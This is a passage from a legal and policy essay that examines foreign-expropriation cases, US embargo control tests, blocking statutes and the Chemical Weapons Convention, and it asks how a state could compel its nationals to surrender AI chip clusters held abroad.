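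The English courts returned to the question in a dispute over the British rights to Cuban songs. Peer, an American-owned group of music publishers, had acquired rights in thousands of Cuban works under contracts signed between the 1930s and the 1950s. Cuban Law 860 of 1960 gave publishers 60 days to submit such contracts for approval. Publishers that did not submit them or obtain approval forfeited their rights. Termidor, a rival publisher, claimed the British rights through a Cuban organisation that relied on this law.

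Termidor argued that Peer had exploited the composers and that English public policy also opposed oppressive contracts. Public policy had blocked a foreign seizure in the case of the Kuwaiti aircraft, and Termidor said that it should also be able to support one. The Court of Appeal rejected the argument in *Peer International Corpn and others v Termidor Music Publishers Ltd and others* (2003). According to Mok, the judges feared that an exception would subordinate English property law to foreign law, force courts to judge the merits of foreign legislation, and cause intractable problems when the property was in a third country. They also said that *Lorentzen* was wrong.

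At trial, Neuberger accepted that a national emergency might justify exceptions but, according to *Peer International Corporation and Others v Termidor Music Publishers*, he thought Parliament would have to grant them. Mok doubts that a peacetime copyright dispute settled the matter for every emergency. Briggs goes further and defends *Lorentzen* as correct, arguing that the rules on foreign law are only one part of the common law and not always the most important. A government could use these arguments in a crisis, but the Court of Appeal's decision is against it. Under the rule that court stated, a transfer of property in England would not take effect even if the owner were compensated.

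Law 860 also resembles a chip register backed by forfeiture. A home state could give owners 120 days to declare their clusters and take title from those who did not. That penalty could work for chips in the home state, but an English court would probably ignore it for chips in London.

### Taking the parent's shares at home

A state can avoid the rule by taking a company instead of the company's foreign property. Spain did this in June 1983, when it took all the shares in Rumasa, a Spanish group that the Mateos family owned, and in Rumasa's Spanish subsidiaries. Rumasa owned Williams & Humbert, an English company that sold sherry under the trade mark "Dry Sack", so Spain gained control of the English company without taking its shares.

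Under its new management, Williams & Humbert sued to recover the trade mark, alleging that the family had diverted it to a company in Jersey. Rumasa and two Spanish banks sued over $46 million that they said had been diverted from one of the banks. The defendants denied wrongdoing and argued that the claims were an attempt to enforce a Spanish penal law in England.

The House of Lords unanimously rejected that defence in *Williams and Humbert Ltd v W. & H. Trade Marks (Jersey) Ltd* (decided 1985, reported 1986). Lord Templeman gave the example of a railway line from Dieppe to Paris. A British law taking the line would not change who owned it. If Britain instead took all the shares in an English company that owned the line, the company would still own the line, and Britain would own the company. France could still use its own powers to take the line. In the Spanish case, the claim to the trade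 mark had belonged to Williams & Humbert throughout.

Compensation had some bearing here. The Spanish law provided for a fair price, and Lord Templeman stressed that states everywhere accept compulsory purchase in the public interest. He said British courts must recognise other governments' acquisitions, subject to limits that protect human rights.

A home state could take the shares of a domestic parent, replace its directors and have the parent vote for its foreign subsidiary to surrender its chips. The subsidiary would own the chips until it handed them over, so no foreign court would have to recognise a seizure. But the state would have to buy an entire business to collect what might be one cluster, and a joint-venture partner or the host state could still block the surrender. A duty on the parent, like the one in section 30 of the British Act, would be much cheaper, but the existing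 directors would be the ones carrying it out.

### How Paribas moved its Swiss subsidiary out of reach

France used the same method on a larger scale in 1981–82. Its nationalisation law covered five industrial groups, 36 banks and two financial companies, and gave shareholders state-guaranteed bonds in exchange for their shares. One of the financial companies, Paribas, had interests in 41 countries, and some of its foreign partners did not want to work with a state-owned bank. Multinational Monitor (1981) quoted the president of an American investment bank, 20 per cent owned by Paribas, as refusing to keep a partner controlled by the French state.

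Paribas's chairman, Pierre Moussa, acted in two steps before the law took effect, according to the December issue of Multinational Monitor (1981). He first moved almost $200 million of the group's international assets from the French parent to its subsidiary Paribas-Suisse. A consortium then bought 60 per cent of Paribas-Suisse through Pargesa, a Swiss finance company. The buyers included the American investment bank and Power Corporation of Canada, and Paribas had stakes in both.

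France could still take every share in the parent, but those shares no longer gave it control of the Swiss company. No Swiss court had to decide whether to recognise the nationalisation. On 10 December 1981, the Communist senators Dumont, Beaudeau and colleagues (1981), in *Proposition de résolution tendant à la création d'une commission d'enquête*, called for a parliamentary inquiry. They said that part of Paribas had escaped through its Swiss and Belgian subsidiaries while Parliament was debating the bill, and they wanted proposals for annulling the transactions. White (1981), in *An unacceptable face*, reported that Moussa had already lost his post by late November.

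Chip owners could use the same manoeuvre, because a treaty negotiation and a parliamentary debate would give them months of warning. A parent could sell control of its foreign subsidiary without moving any chips. A rule requiring permission for such sales, like the one in Britain's exchange controls, would have to start before the surrender duty, perhaps when the government published its bill.

The French legislature also anticipated trouble abroad, and exempted from nationalisation banks in which non-residents or companies based abroad held most of the capital. France's constitutional court accepted this exemption in *Décision n° 81−132 DC du 16 janvier 1982* (Conseil constitutionnel, 1982), holding that Parliament could take account of the international difficulties that nationalising those banks might cause without breaching the principle of equality. A similar exemption for chips would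 be riskier, since foreign-owned clusters inside the home state would keep running.

Other provisions let the managers of nationalised companies sell foreign subsidiaries and branches where another country's laws or practices made it necessary. The Conseil constitutionnel struck those provisions down, according to the record of a debate in the Assemblée nationale (1982) later that month. A chip statute will also need a way to deal with host states that obstruct surrender, but selling a foreign subsidiary would leave its cluster running.

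### Title to the chips and duties on their owner

Under these cases, a law that transfers title to the state is a weak tool for reaching chips abroad. Suppose a statute makes the home state the owner of all its nationals' H100s, and one national sells 200 of them in London. An English court would probably treat the seller as the owner and let the buyer keep them.

The state could have a stronger claim if it acquired title while the chips were still on its own territory and the former owner then smuggled them to London, because it could rely on the principle in *Luther v Sagor*. It might still have to show that it was claiming its own property and not asking the court to enforce a penalty.

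Parties to a treaty can also change the result among themselves. In Britain, a treaty generally needs legislation before courts can apply it to private property, and *Slatford* shows that a judge may read that legislation narrowly. Each party's implementing statute would therefore need a clause requiring its courts to give effect to the other parties' surrender orders.

A duty on the owner avoids the dispute over title. The national in London still owns the chips and can switch them off or ship them home if local law allows it, without any court having to recognise a seizure. If the national refuses, the rule against enforcing foreign public law will probably stop the home state from suing in London to enforce the duty. That state can still impose penalties at home, and US courts have used orders directed at a person to reach conduct and property abroad.

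## US orders to foreign subsidiaries and the resistance they met, 1950–2021

Since 1950 the United States has restricted the trade of foreign companies that Americans own or control. Its orders were embargoes, so a company could comply by refusing a sale. Host states still objected, and some passed laws that forbid companies to obey the orders.

### The control test in the embargo rules

After China entered the Korean War, President Truman declared a national emergency on 16 December 1950. The Treasury's Foreign Assets Control Regulations then embargoed China and North Korea by prohibiting any "person subject to the jurisdiction of the United States" from dealing in property in which either country or its nationals had an interest. According to *The Trading with the Enemy Act and the Controlled Canadian Corporation* (Corcoran, 1968), this phrase covered US citizens and residents, anyone actually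 within the United States, corporations organised under US law, and any organisation, "wheresoever organized or doing business", that those persons owned or controlled. A Canadian company with an American parent was therefore subject to the same embargo as the parent, even if it had never done business in the United States. The Treasury used a broader version of the phrase in its 1961 gold regulations.

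The regulations did not define "owned or controlled". Corcoran thought the most reasonable reading was ownership of a majority of the shares, but noted in a follow-up article, *The Trading with the Enemy Act*, that the Treasury reportedly considered 40 per cent enough if one American company held it and the remaining shares were widely spread among foreigners. The aluminium producer Alcan was a harder case because it had no American parent that could give it orders, even though Americans owned about 60 per cent of its common shares in 1966. Those shares were spread among some 25,000 Americans, and only four of the company's fourteen directors were US citizens.

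The Treasury used almost the same definition for its embargo on Cuba in 1963, and a slightly narrower version remains in force in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Person subject to the jurisdiction of the United States*. The owners or controllers must now be US citizens, residents or organisations, so the rule no longer covers a foreign company owned or controlled by a foreigner who is only visiting the United States.

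The Treasury also relaxed the embargoes without giving up its claim of jurisdiction. The 1963 Cuban rules covered controlled foreign companies but gave most of them, except banks, a general licence to trade with Cuba. In December 1969 the Treasury issued a similar licence for China. Companies still could not use US goods or dollar accounts for this trade. A chip statute could likewise cover all foreign subsidiaries and license those in states with equivalent monitoring. If a host state left the treaty, the home state could withdraw the licence without passing a new law.

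The Cuban licence did not cover individual Americans. According to Corcoran, the Treasury believed that if a company with even one US citizen on its board traded with Cuba, that director could be threatened with prosecution. He doubted that the law supported this, since the statute required a wilful violation. But most US-controlled companies had an American director or officer, so the threat could stop trade that the licence allowed.

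### Quiet compliance in Canada

To avoid acting directly against Canadian companies, the Treasury warned their American shareholders that they would be liable if the companies traded with China, and it expected the American parent to apply for any licence. The maximum penalty was a $10,000 fine and ten years in prison. Corcoran argued that the rules did not authorise the Treasury to punish shareholders for a company's acts, but he found no court case that tested the point. Parents also complied because they feared bad publicity and losing government contracts.

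The method was so discreet that Canadian ministers seem not to have known about it for seven years. In 1958 Parliament heard a report that Ford's Canadian subsidiary had been unable to consider an order for 1,000 vehicles for China. The next year a member read out letters from other companies to an export agent who wanted to sell their goods in China. Several Canadian subsidiaries had passed his inquiry to their American parents, which handled all exports. The trade Canada lost is hard to measure because orders that never reached a subsidiary left little trace. The minister of trade said he had no direct proof that anyone had placed the Ford order.

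In July 1958 President Eisenhower told Prime Minister Diefenbaker that the United States would consider exempting a parent company if its subsidiary's refusal of an order might affect the Canadian economy. Rayonier, a pulp producer, quickly got a licence under this arrangement, but its sale fell through. Alcan turned down a Chinese order worth a million dollars that year, during a recession. Its refusal is the clearest early example of a company complying because it feared for its sales in the United States, even though US law may not have applied to it.

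Canada had no obvious legal remedy. As Corcoran pointed out, a law could hardly require a company to trade with China when it might have ordinary business reasons to refuse. Host-state officials might never hear about a lost order for trucks, but they would probably notice a chip surrender if it brought foreign inspectors to a data centre or required an application to export 2,000 H100s.

### Fruehauf: a French court replaces the management

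The Fruehauf Corporation of Detroit owned two-thirds of Fruehauf-France, which made truck trailers, and French investors owned the rest. Fruehauf-France had already signed a contract to supply 60 trailers to the French truck maker Berliet, which planned to export them to China, when the US government objected. The American parent then told Fruehauf-France to cancel, but Berliet refused to release it from the contract and threatened to sue.

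According to Quimbee's case brief, *Fruehauf Corp. v. Massardy*, Berliet accounted for 40 per cent of the subsidiary's exports. Cancellation could have cost more than five million francs in damages, and over 600 employees would have lost their jobs if the company had collapsed. Raoul Massardy, its president and general manager, eventually resigned. He and other French directors asked the commercial court to intervene, while the American directors argued that a court had no authority to interfere in the company's management.

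The court appointed an administrator to take temporary control and carry out the contract, and the Paris Court of Appeal upheld this in May 1965. The judges relied on the company's own interests and on French jobs, so they did not need to rule that the American embargo was unlawful. The US government then dropped any charge against the companies, according to Gestri's *Jurisdiction over Private Extra-Territorial Activities under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (1991). Corcoran found no sign that the government had tried to prosecute the parent.

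Compulsion by the host state decided this case and also protected the parent company. The parent, in Detroit, had given the order that the US government wanted, but could no longer make the subsidiary obey after the administrator took over. That would probably have been a complete defence under Britain's section 30, which required residents to do only what they could.

A host state's court could use the same method for a data centre that had signed contracts with local customers. This would be easiest in a joint venture or a company with local minority shareholders, who could bring the case. In a wholly owned subsidiary, every shareholder might support the surrender, so the customers or the government would need another legal basis for stopping it.

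### The Soviet pipeline, 1982

The largest dispute over the control test concerned a pipeline that would carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. On 30 December 1981, after Poland's government imposed martial law, the United States restricted exports of oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. The restrictions blocked General Electric from exporting rotors for the compressors that European companies were to supply (Congressional Research Service, 1982).

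On 18 June 1982 President Reagan decided to extend the controls to foreign subsidiaries of US companies and to foreign companies that made equipment under US licences. His message to Congress, published by the Reagan Library (1982), gave the aim as advancing reconciliation in Poland. The new rules took effect on 22 June and affected contracts that companies were already carrying out. They covered three kinds of export to the Soviet Union:

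- foreign companies' re-exports of American equipment and components
- exports of non-American goods by companies that Americans owned or controlled
- exports of certain foreign products made with US technical data.

Only the second rule needed the control test. The first and third applied to goods and technology wherever they went, and the United States later developed similar rules for AI chips. The government had prepared for this kind of rule long before. Since the early 1950s, contracts to sell or license US technology abroad had required the buyer to follow US rules on resale, according to another Congressional Research Service (1982) briefing.

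Europe's governments wanted the gas and the equipment orders, and they resisted in different ways, France most strongly. Britain used a blocking statute, a host-state law that forbids or penalises compliance with specified foreign laws or orders. Italy said its companies would honour their contracts but, according to the CIA's *Outlook for the Siberia-to-Western Europe Natural Gas Pipeline*, had not yet ordered them to do so.

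### Dresser France between two orders

Dresser France made compressors for the project. Dresser Industries of Dallas owned almost all of Dresser France through a Liechtenstein company. In August 1982 the French government requisitioned the subsidiary's services and ordered it to deliver the compressors. Dresser France therefore faced French penalties if it withheld them and US penalties if it shipped them.

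Dresser Industries and Dresser France sued in Washington on 23 August to stop the Commerce Department from punishing the subsidiary, according to an order by US district judge Joyce Hens Green. The Christian Science Monitor reported in *US readies pipeline penalties* that another judge, Thomas Flannery, had cleared the way for sanctions. In France, opposition politicians criticised President Mitterrand for forcing the company to act. Dresser France shipped equipment on 26 August.

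The United States then cut off Dresser France's access to American exports and technology. It later limited the sanction to oil and gas equipment and technology, but these were the subsidiary's main business. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *International Trade Administration, Department of Commerce Orders to U.S. Foreign Subsidiaries* (1982) covers similar measures against subsidiaries in Italy, West Germany and Britain. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, published *Standing Firm on the Pipeline* (1982) the day after the shipment. The paper praised the American response as tough and responsible.

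France could make the company deliver but could not prevent the United States from cutting off its supplies. The American sanctions penalized the company for disobeying but did not stop the shipment. They also seemed unlikely to stop the pipeline, because the CIA thought the most probable outcome was that the French company Alsthom-Atlantique would make the 40 rotors General Electric could not export. The agency expected the Soviet Union to face serious difficulty only if it had to rely mainly on Soviet equipment.

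Reagan lifted the controls on 13 November 1982, after talks with the allies about a common policy on trade with the Soviet bloc. These talks ended the dispute, but European governments had also compelled companies to defy the controls, which made keeping them harmful to everyone, including American companies with European subsidiaries.

A home state that tried to collect chips in this way would have the same power to cut off supplies. That threat would matter most to a subsidiary that needed replacement parts, software or new chips. It would matter much less to one that expected to lose all its chips anyway, because an owner who wants to keep the existing cluster would lose little from a ban on future deliveries.

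### Sensor: the embargo in a Dutch court

The pipeline controls also came before a court in The Hague. Sensor Nederland, a Dutch subsidiary of the American company Geosource, had received an order from the French company Compagnie Européenne des Pétroles for 2,400 strings of geophones, instruments that detect vibrations in the ground, under delivery terms that named the Soviet Union. According to Quimbee's *Compagnie Europeenne des Petroles S.A. v. Sensor Nederland B.V*, Sensor refused to deliver, saying it had to respect the US embargo.

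On 17 September 1982 the District Court ordered Sensor to fulfil the contract. According to Gestri, the court held that applying the embargo to Sensor had no basis in international law. Sensor was Dutch because it was organised under Dutch law and had its registered office and real centre of administration in the Netherlands. The case also raised the protective principle and jurisdiction based on domestic effects, according to the published summary, *Compagnie Européenne des Pétroles SA v. Sensor Nederland BV* (1982).

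Legal argument did decide this case. The court rejected Sensor's claim that the American order excused it from performing the contract, but the ruling did not protect Sensor from penalties in the United States. Conversely, a subsidiary that broke contracts with its customers by surrendering chips might satisfy the state that ordered the surrender, but a local court could award the customers damages.

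### The arguments for and against the control test

Corcoran took the American case for applying embargoes to foreign subsidiaries largely from Kingman Brewster, a legal scholar who had studied US business in Canada. The purposes were to deprive the target country of goods and to treat American businesses equally. If an embargo stopped at the border, companies with foreign subsidiaries could continue to trade while purely domestic companies lost the business. Companies would also have a reason to move the trade to their subsidiaries.

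Corcoran doubted that blocking the subsidiaries would serve either purpose. China could buy most of what it wanted from companies that Americans did not own, so its supplies would barely fall. He also saw no sign that setting up a foreign company just to evade the embargo would be profitable, because one country was unlikely to provide most of the company's sales.

These objections are weaker for chips. Moving truck manufacturing abroad takes a factory and new workers, but a parent company can send computing work to a foreign subsidiary's data centre over a network. If a surrender statute exempted foreign subsidiaries, companies would have good reason to place their next clusters with them. The duty also removes existing chips, whereas a customer whose truck order is blocked buys from another supplier. But Corcoran's first objection would still apply to any group of states that joined a treaty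 without the other main owners of chips.

The European Community's *Comments on the U.S. Regulations Concerning Trade with the U.S.S.R* (1982), delivered in August, argued against the control test. Citing *Barcelona Traction* for the traditional tests of corporate nationality, it argued that a company formed in Europe, with its registered office there, was European whoever owned it. On this view, the US rules regulated foreign companies' conduct outside American territory, and in effect required them to carry out American policy where the Community had its own. The Community also argued that goods and technology have no nationality, and that governments should not use private contracts to get around the limits on their jurisdiction.

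In its note, the European Community argued that the protective principle could not justify the controls, because the United States had adopted them under the foreign-policy section of its export law, not the national-security section, and so had not itself claimed a threat to its security. A chip statute would almost certainly rest on national security. But the Community applied the principle only to acts that developed legal systems generally treat as crimes, and owning a data centre is not one of them.

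The Community also pointed out that the United States' own law against foreign boycotts stopped American companies from serving other countries' foreign policies in much the same way. It asked Washington to weigh how far the required conduct would take place in Europe, the nationality of the people involved and their justified expectations. Those factors would weigh against a surrender duty in a non-party state, where the chips, staff and customers might all be located.

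European practice did not always match the protest. Gestri notes that the Community applied its competition law to foreign parents by treating them and their European subsidiaries as one economic unit. Sweden's 1979 law against investment in South Africa covered foreign subsidiaries of Swedish companies, and Denmark adopted similar legislation. These laws served a cause with wide international backing, and a ban on new investment did not require a subsidiary to give up anything it already had.

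In 1968 the Treasury extended US sanctions on Rhodesia to all US-controlled foreign companies. These sanctions had international backing because they implemented a United Nations embargo. Corcoran thought that other states might find such controls easier to accept, although he expected them to have little economic effect. The comparison suggests that resistance depends heavily on whether the host state shares the policy. Gestri left open whether exceptional circumstances might justify lifting the corporate veil, but he found it hard to imagine that states which had opposed the American claims would write the same reach into a treaty.

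### What the blocking statutes forbid

Britain's Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980 lets a minister identify a foreign measure that regulates international trade, applies outside the foreign state's territory and threatens British trading interests. The minister can then direct people who do business in Britain not to comply with it. In certain cases, the minister can also forbid them to give commercial documents or information to foreign authorities. Anyone who disobeys can be fined.

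On 30 June 1982 the British government used the first of these powers against the pipeline controls. The trade minister, Peter Rees, told Parliament that he had informed the US Secretary of Commerce of the order and strongly objected to the controls (Hansard, 1982). In August the government directed four companies not to comply. The two stages let Britain warn Washington before binding companies, and a host state could do the same when a home state announced a deadline for surrendering chips. The power over documents is also relevant, because a surrender duty begins with a declaration of the chips.

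Canada's Foreign Extraterritorial Measures Act, passed in 1984, deals more directly with the quiet pressure that had worked in the 1950s. The Attorney General, with the agreement of the foreign minister, can forbid people in Canada to comply with a foreign trade measure that harms significant Canadian interests or infringes Canadian sovereignty. The ban can also cover instructions and "intimations of policy" from anyone able to influence the company, such as its parent. Companies may also have to report such instructions.

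After Congress ended licences for foreign subsidiaries' trade with Cuba in 1992, Canada used these powers to forbid Canadian companies to comply with the US measures on that trade. The order applies even if compliance is only one of a company's reasons for refusing a deal. In early 1997 Wal-Mart's Canadian subsidiary took Cuban-made pyjamas off its shelves, then put them back after the Canadian government began to investigate. A similar order for chips would block attempts to reach a subsidiary's chips by placing the surrender duty on its parent, because the subsidiary could not lawfully follow the parent's instructions.

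The European Union's Council Regulation (EC) No 2271/96 forbids companies formed in the Union, and Union citizens and residents, from complying with the foreign laws it lists, either directly or through a subsidiary. They must report to the European Commission if those laws affect their interests, and they can recover damages for harm the laws cause them. Courts in the Union may not enforce foreign judgments that give effect to the listed laws. A company can ask the Commission for permission to comply if not complying would seriously damage its own interests or those of the Union.

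The Regulation therefore covers an American company's Dutch subsidiary but generally not its Dutch branch, so it would not stop the branch from obeying a surrender order.

Britain and Canada have to issue an order before these laws block a foreign one, and the European Union has to put the foreign law on its list. A treaty party could promise not to take those steps against another party's surrender statute. A state outside the treaty would remain free to block the statute, and China has since written its own blocking rules.

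### Iran, the parent's penalty and *Bank Melli*

In 2012 Congress combined the control test with liability for the parent. Section 218 of the Iran Threat Reduction and Syria Human Rights Act required the President to prohibit foreign companies owned or controlled by Americans from knowingly doing business with Iran that would be unlawful for an American. According to the preamble to the *Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations*, the section also made the US parent liable for civil penalties if the foreign company broke the rules. The prohibition appears in the Code of Federal Regulations under *Prohibitions on foreign entities owned or controlled by U.S. persons*.

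Congress had now expressly authorised punishing shareholders, which removed the doubt Corcoran had raised. The United States could also collect the penalty at home without bringing the subsidiary to court. A chip statute that copied this liability would need a defence of inability like the one in section 30.

Congress exempted parent companies that sold the foreign subsidiary or stopped doing business with it within 180 days. That made sense for an embargo meant to keep American companies out of Iran, but the same exemption would defeat a duty to surrender chips.

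The section caused less conflict at first, when the European Union also had strong sanctions on Iran. US and EU policies diverged after the United States withdrew from the Iran nuclear agreement in 2018. That August, the EU added the 2012 Act and the American regulations on Iran to its list of blocked laws. A European subsidiary of a US company could then break European law by obeying the rule that its parent had to enforce.

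The leading judgment on the Regulation, *Bank Melli Iran v Telekom Deutschland*, concerned a German company outside the control test. Telekom Deutschland supplied telephone and internet services to the Hamburg branch of Bank Melli, an Iranian state-owned bank. In November 2018 the United States put the bank on its sanctions list, and Telekom ended the contracts within days. Its parent group earned about half its revenue in the United States and could have faced sanctions there for dealing with the bank, so, like Alcan sixty years earlier, it risked losing access to the American market.

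The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in December 2021 that the Regulation forbids companies to comply with the listed laws even without an order from an American authority. A company may still end a contract without giving a reason where national law allows it. But if the evidence suggests at first sight that it acted to comply with a listed law, the company must prove that it had another reason.

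A national court can then cancel the termination, unless doing so would have disproportionate consequences for the company. The court must weigh the Regulation's aims against the company's possible losses, and it can take into account that Telekom had not asked the Commission for permission to comply. The judgment strengthened the Regulation, but the American threat can still affect the outcome, because a company that stands to lose half its group's business has a serious argument that forcing it to continue would be disproportionate.

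For chips, the rule on proof would matter most when an owner shut a cluster down. A subsidiary could say that electricity had become too expensive or that the chips were out of date, and a court might believe it. The subsidiary would have much more trouble finding a business reason for shipping working H100s to a monitored facility in the home state just before a treaty deadline. A host state's blocking statute would therefore be more effective against moving the chips than against switching them off.

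## Whom the Chemical Weapons Convention reaches abroad, 1984–2026

Two years after the pipeline dispute, diplomats at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva began drafting a treaty that would require states to make law for their nationals abroad. States signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, and it entered into force on 29 April 1997. It bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons, and requires its parties to destroy any they have. Private companies make and trade many of the chemicals the Convention covers, and each party needs an implementing statute to bind them, as it would under a chip treaty. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the agency in The Hague that supervises the Convention, reports on how many parties have passed one.

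### The drafting of Article VII

Article VII of the negotiators' draft, known as the rolling text, dealt with private activities. According to Gestri, its first two duties were territorial. Each party had to prohibit individuals and legal persons, such as companies, from doing anything the Convention forbade a state to do, if they did it on the party's territory or in another place under its jurisdiction, such as a ship flying its flag. Each party also had to prevent such activity in any place under its control, which Gestri took to mean places where a state holds actual power, such as occupied territory or a military base abroad.

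The 1990 draft had no clause on nationals abroad. When the chairman of the negotiating committee consulted the delegations, they agreed about territory but differed over how far they were "able and/or willing" to apply criminal law to their people and companies abroad.

The pipeline dispute had been about whether the United States was allowed to regulate companies in Europe, whereas the new treaty might oblige every party to regulate conduct abroad. Koplow wrote about this problem in the *Yale Journal of International Law* in 1990. A year later, Gestri wrote that an effective ban would probably need wider jurisdiction than states generally accepted, but that the governments that had opposed the American claims were reluctant to codify similar ones. The American government was cautious too. At a congressional hearing in June 1989, Under Secretary of State Bartholomew seemed to rule out applying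 US sanctions law extraterritorially to firms that helped other countries acquire chemical weapons.

The 1991 version added a clause requiring each party to extend its penal law to prohibited activities "undertaken anywhere" by natural persons of its nationality, including in states outside the treaty. Gestri concluded from the drafting record that nationality was the only basis for jurisdiction abroad that the delegations could agree on. Universal jurisdiction was unrealistic because customary international law still allowed a state to develop and produce chemical weapons.

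The new clause did not mention companies. Gestri warned that a company from a state party could therefore get around the Convention by working in a state that had not joined. He cited reports that firms in developing countries, particularly India, had sold large quantities of chemical weapons material to Iraq and other Middle Eastern states, and that Western nationals controlled these firms.

He thought part of the gap would be easy to close. The Convention could require each party to bar all companies incorporated under its law from prohibited activities anywhere, including through their foreign branches. Because this rule would rest on nationality, he expected no special objections to it. He left the question of foreign subsidiaries open.

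The negotiators did not adopt even the easier proposal. The final paragraph 1, in the OPCW's *Article VII*, has three parts:

- Under (a), a party must prohibit natural and legal persons from prohibited activities on its territory or in any other place under its jurisdiction, and must enact penal legislation for this purpose.
- Under (b), it must not permit such activities in any place under its control.
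- Under (c), it must extend that penal legislation to prohibited activities anywhere by natural persons of its nationality, "in conformity with international law".

The main change from 1991 was in (a), which now expressly required penalties at home for companies as well as people. The OPCW secretariat's *Compliance with Article VII* (1998) confirmed that the duty to cover conduct abroad applies to natural persons, not to legal persons such as companies. That duty is a minimum, so a party may also cover its companies' conduct abroad.

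The Convention does not define the closing words of (c). They probably preserve the ordinary limits on jurisdiction over nationals. One of these, which Gestri takes from the international lawyer Brownlie, is that a state should not force its nationals living abroad to break local law. That limit will rarely matter for chemical weapons, since few governments would order a foreign resident to make nerve agent. It would matter often for chips, because the country where the national lives could create the conflict just by refusing an export licence.

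### Reaching a subsidiary through its people

Article VII covers some of the people who run foreign subsidiaries, although it does not mention the subsidiaries themselves. Suppose a company in a party state owns a subsidiary in a non-party state, and the subsidiary starts to make a nerve agent. If the plant manager is a citizen of the company's home state, he commits a crime under that state's law. A local manager doing the same job commits no crime under that law unless the home state has gone beyond the treaty. The subsidiary itself has no duty under the home state's law.

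The parent is more exposed. Model legislation that the OPCW's predecessor body circulated in 1996, and that the 1998 note reprints, makes it an offence to "assist, encourage or induce, in any way" anyone to engage in a prohibited activity. A parent that sent engineers or instructions from its head office would break this rule at home, and a court could convict it without disregarding the subsidiary's separate existence.

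Malta's statute also forbids financing. *Use of the Web Edition of the Manual for National Implementation* (Tanzman and Kellman, 2000) includes its text in a prototype statute assembled from laws that states had already enacted. Tanzman and Kellman also found that most states punish a company if a senior official directed the offence, and that most hold an officer liable for failing to supervise subordinates adequately. A national who sits on a foreign subsidiary's board may therefore have good reason to object or resign.

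The gap that worried Gestri is therefore narrower than it appears from the wording of (c). A parent can still own a subsidiary that runs itself with local staff and money, but a sizeable weapons programme would probably need more help from the group.

A chip statute could copy the rule on assistance by forbidding domestic parent companies to send money, staff, software or computing work to an undeclared cluster abroad. This might make the cluster much less useful to the corporate group, but it would not force the subsidiary to surrender the chips. The subsidiary could keep its local engineers and rent the hardware to local customers, whereas a chemical plant cut off from its suppliers may have to stop production.

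### National statutes compared

Parties have implemented (c) in different ways. Australia's law, as Tanzman and Kellman reproduce it, applies to acts and omissions by its citizens outside Australia and to acts on board its ships and aircraft. It covers an Australian engineer in a foreign plant but not an Australian company operating abroad through a branch, because a company is not a citizen.

The British Chemical Weapons Act 1996 does cover the branch. Its main offences apply to acts outside the United Kingdom by UK nationals, Scottish partnerships and bodies incorporated under the law of any part of the United Kingdom. Gestri had recommended this rule for the treaty.

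Even so, incorporation is a narrow test for a corporate group with companies in several jurisdictions. Jersey, Guernsey and the Isle of Man are not part of the United Kingdom, so a company formed in Jersey is outside the British definition. An OPCW compendium of national laws lists separate British instruments on chemical weapons for each of these islands, and another from 2005 for the overseas territories. If a chip statute left out such places, owners would have an obvious location for the company that holds title to their hardware.

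The U.S. ban, section 229 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, was later at issue in *Bond v. United States*. It applies to conduct within the country, conduct abroad by a US national, conduct against a US national abroad, and conduct against property anywhere that the federal government owns, leases or uses. The chapter takes its definition of "national" from immigration law, which deals with people, so the second category does not clearly include conduct by an American company's foreign branch. The third would be hard to adapt to chips because it depends on who the victim is, and an undeclared cluster has no victim.

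Sweden dropped the nationality requirement, so its courts can try anyone for a crime against the Convention, wherever it was committed. A Swedish court could try the foreign manager of a Swedish-owned plant, or a manager with no connection to Sweden. The OPCW's secretariat observed in 1998 that this made the offence, for Sweden, an international crime of universal jurisdiction. It also argued that as nearly all states joined the Convention, the Convention's rules could come to bind even non-parties as customary law. That argument is stronger now that the Convention has 193 parties, but it would not apply to a chip treaty with a dozen members.

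None of these provisions covers a foreign company on the ground that nationals own or control it. The American omission is the most telling. When Congress enacted section 229 in 1998 without a control test, the Treasury had been applying one to foreign subsidiaries for almost half a century, and nearly every government condemned chemical weapons. The Convention therefore offers someone drafting a duty to surrender chips much less precedent for covering subsidiaries than the embargo rules do.

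The Convention bars the production, acquisition, retention or use of Schedule 1 chemicals, the most dangerous it lists, outside the territory of its parties. The OPCW's *National Legislation Implementation Kit for the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2010), a set of sample clauses, would make it an offence for "any person" to do this in a non-party state, and advises that "person" should include companies. Read literally, the clause would cover a subsidiary in a non-party state. But the kit's general clause on conduct abroad covers only natural persons, so a court might read the offence the same way. A drafter who wants to cover companies in non-party states should say so expressly and specify their link to the home state.

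### Powers over the weapons themselves

The same kit has very different rules for people and for things. Under its clause on conduct abroad, a national who commits an offence outside the state's jurisdiction "is deemed to have committed it" in a place under that jurisdiction, so the state can prosecute him.

Its forfeiture clause is territorial. A chemical weapon found "in any place under the jurisdiction" of the state becomes state property. Any competent officer may then seize it without a warrant, and the state stores it until disposal. Other clauses let the authorities seize a suspected production plant, suspend its work and, once they confirm what it is, close it and have it destroyed or converted.

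The two clauses differ in reach. If a national keeps nerve agent in a non-party state, he is a criminal in his own country, because the law treats his possession as if it had happened at home. But his country has no claim to the nerve agent, because the law does not treat the weapon itself as if it were there.

Inspection has the same limit, because it depends on a court whose warrant local police will carry out. The kit provides for international inspections in any place under the state's jurisdiction, and an operator that does not object in time is presumed to consent. If the operator objects, the national authority applies for a search warrant, and an appeal does not delay the inspection.

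The enacted laws in Tanzman and Kellman's prototype are less explicit about place. A South African provision lets officials seize controlled goods held without a permit. An Australian one lets a court order the forfeiture of any substance or article that a convicted person used in the offence. Since the Australian offences can take place abroad, a court might order the forfeiture of equipment in another country. But the equipment would stay where it was, and after *Peer* an English court would probably not accept that an Australian order had changed the ownership of equipment in London. The British Act lets officials remove, immobilise and destroy suspected weapons, but under *Lotus* they could not do this in another country without its consent.

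The Convention deals with this limit by dividing responsibility among its parties. Each party acts against weapons on its own territory, whoever owns them, and against its own nationals, wherever they are. If one party's national has a weapon in another party's territory, the host state has its own duty to deal with the weapon.

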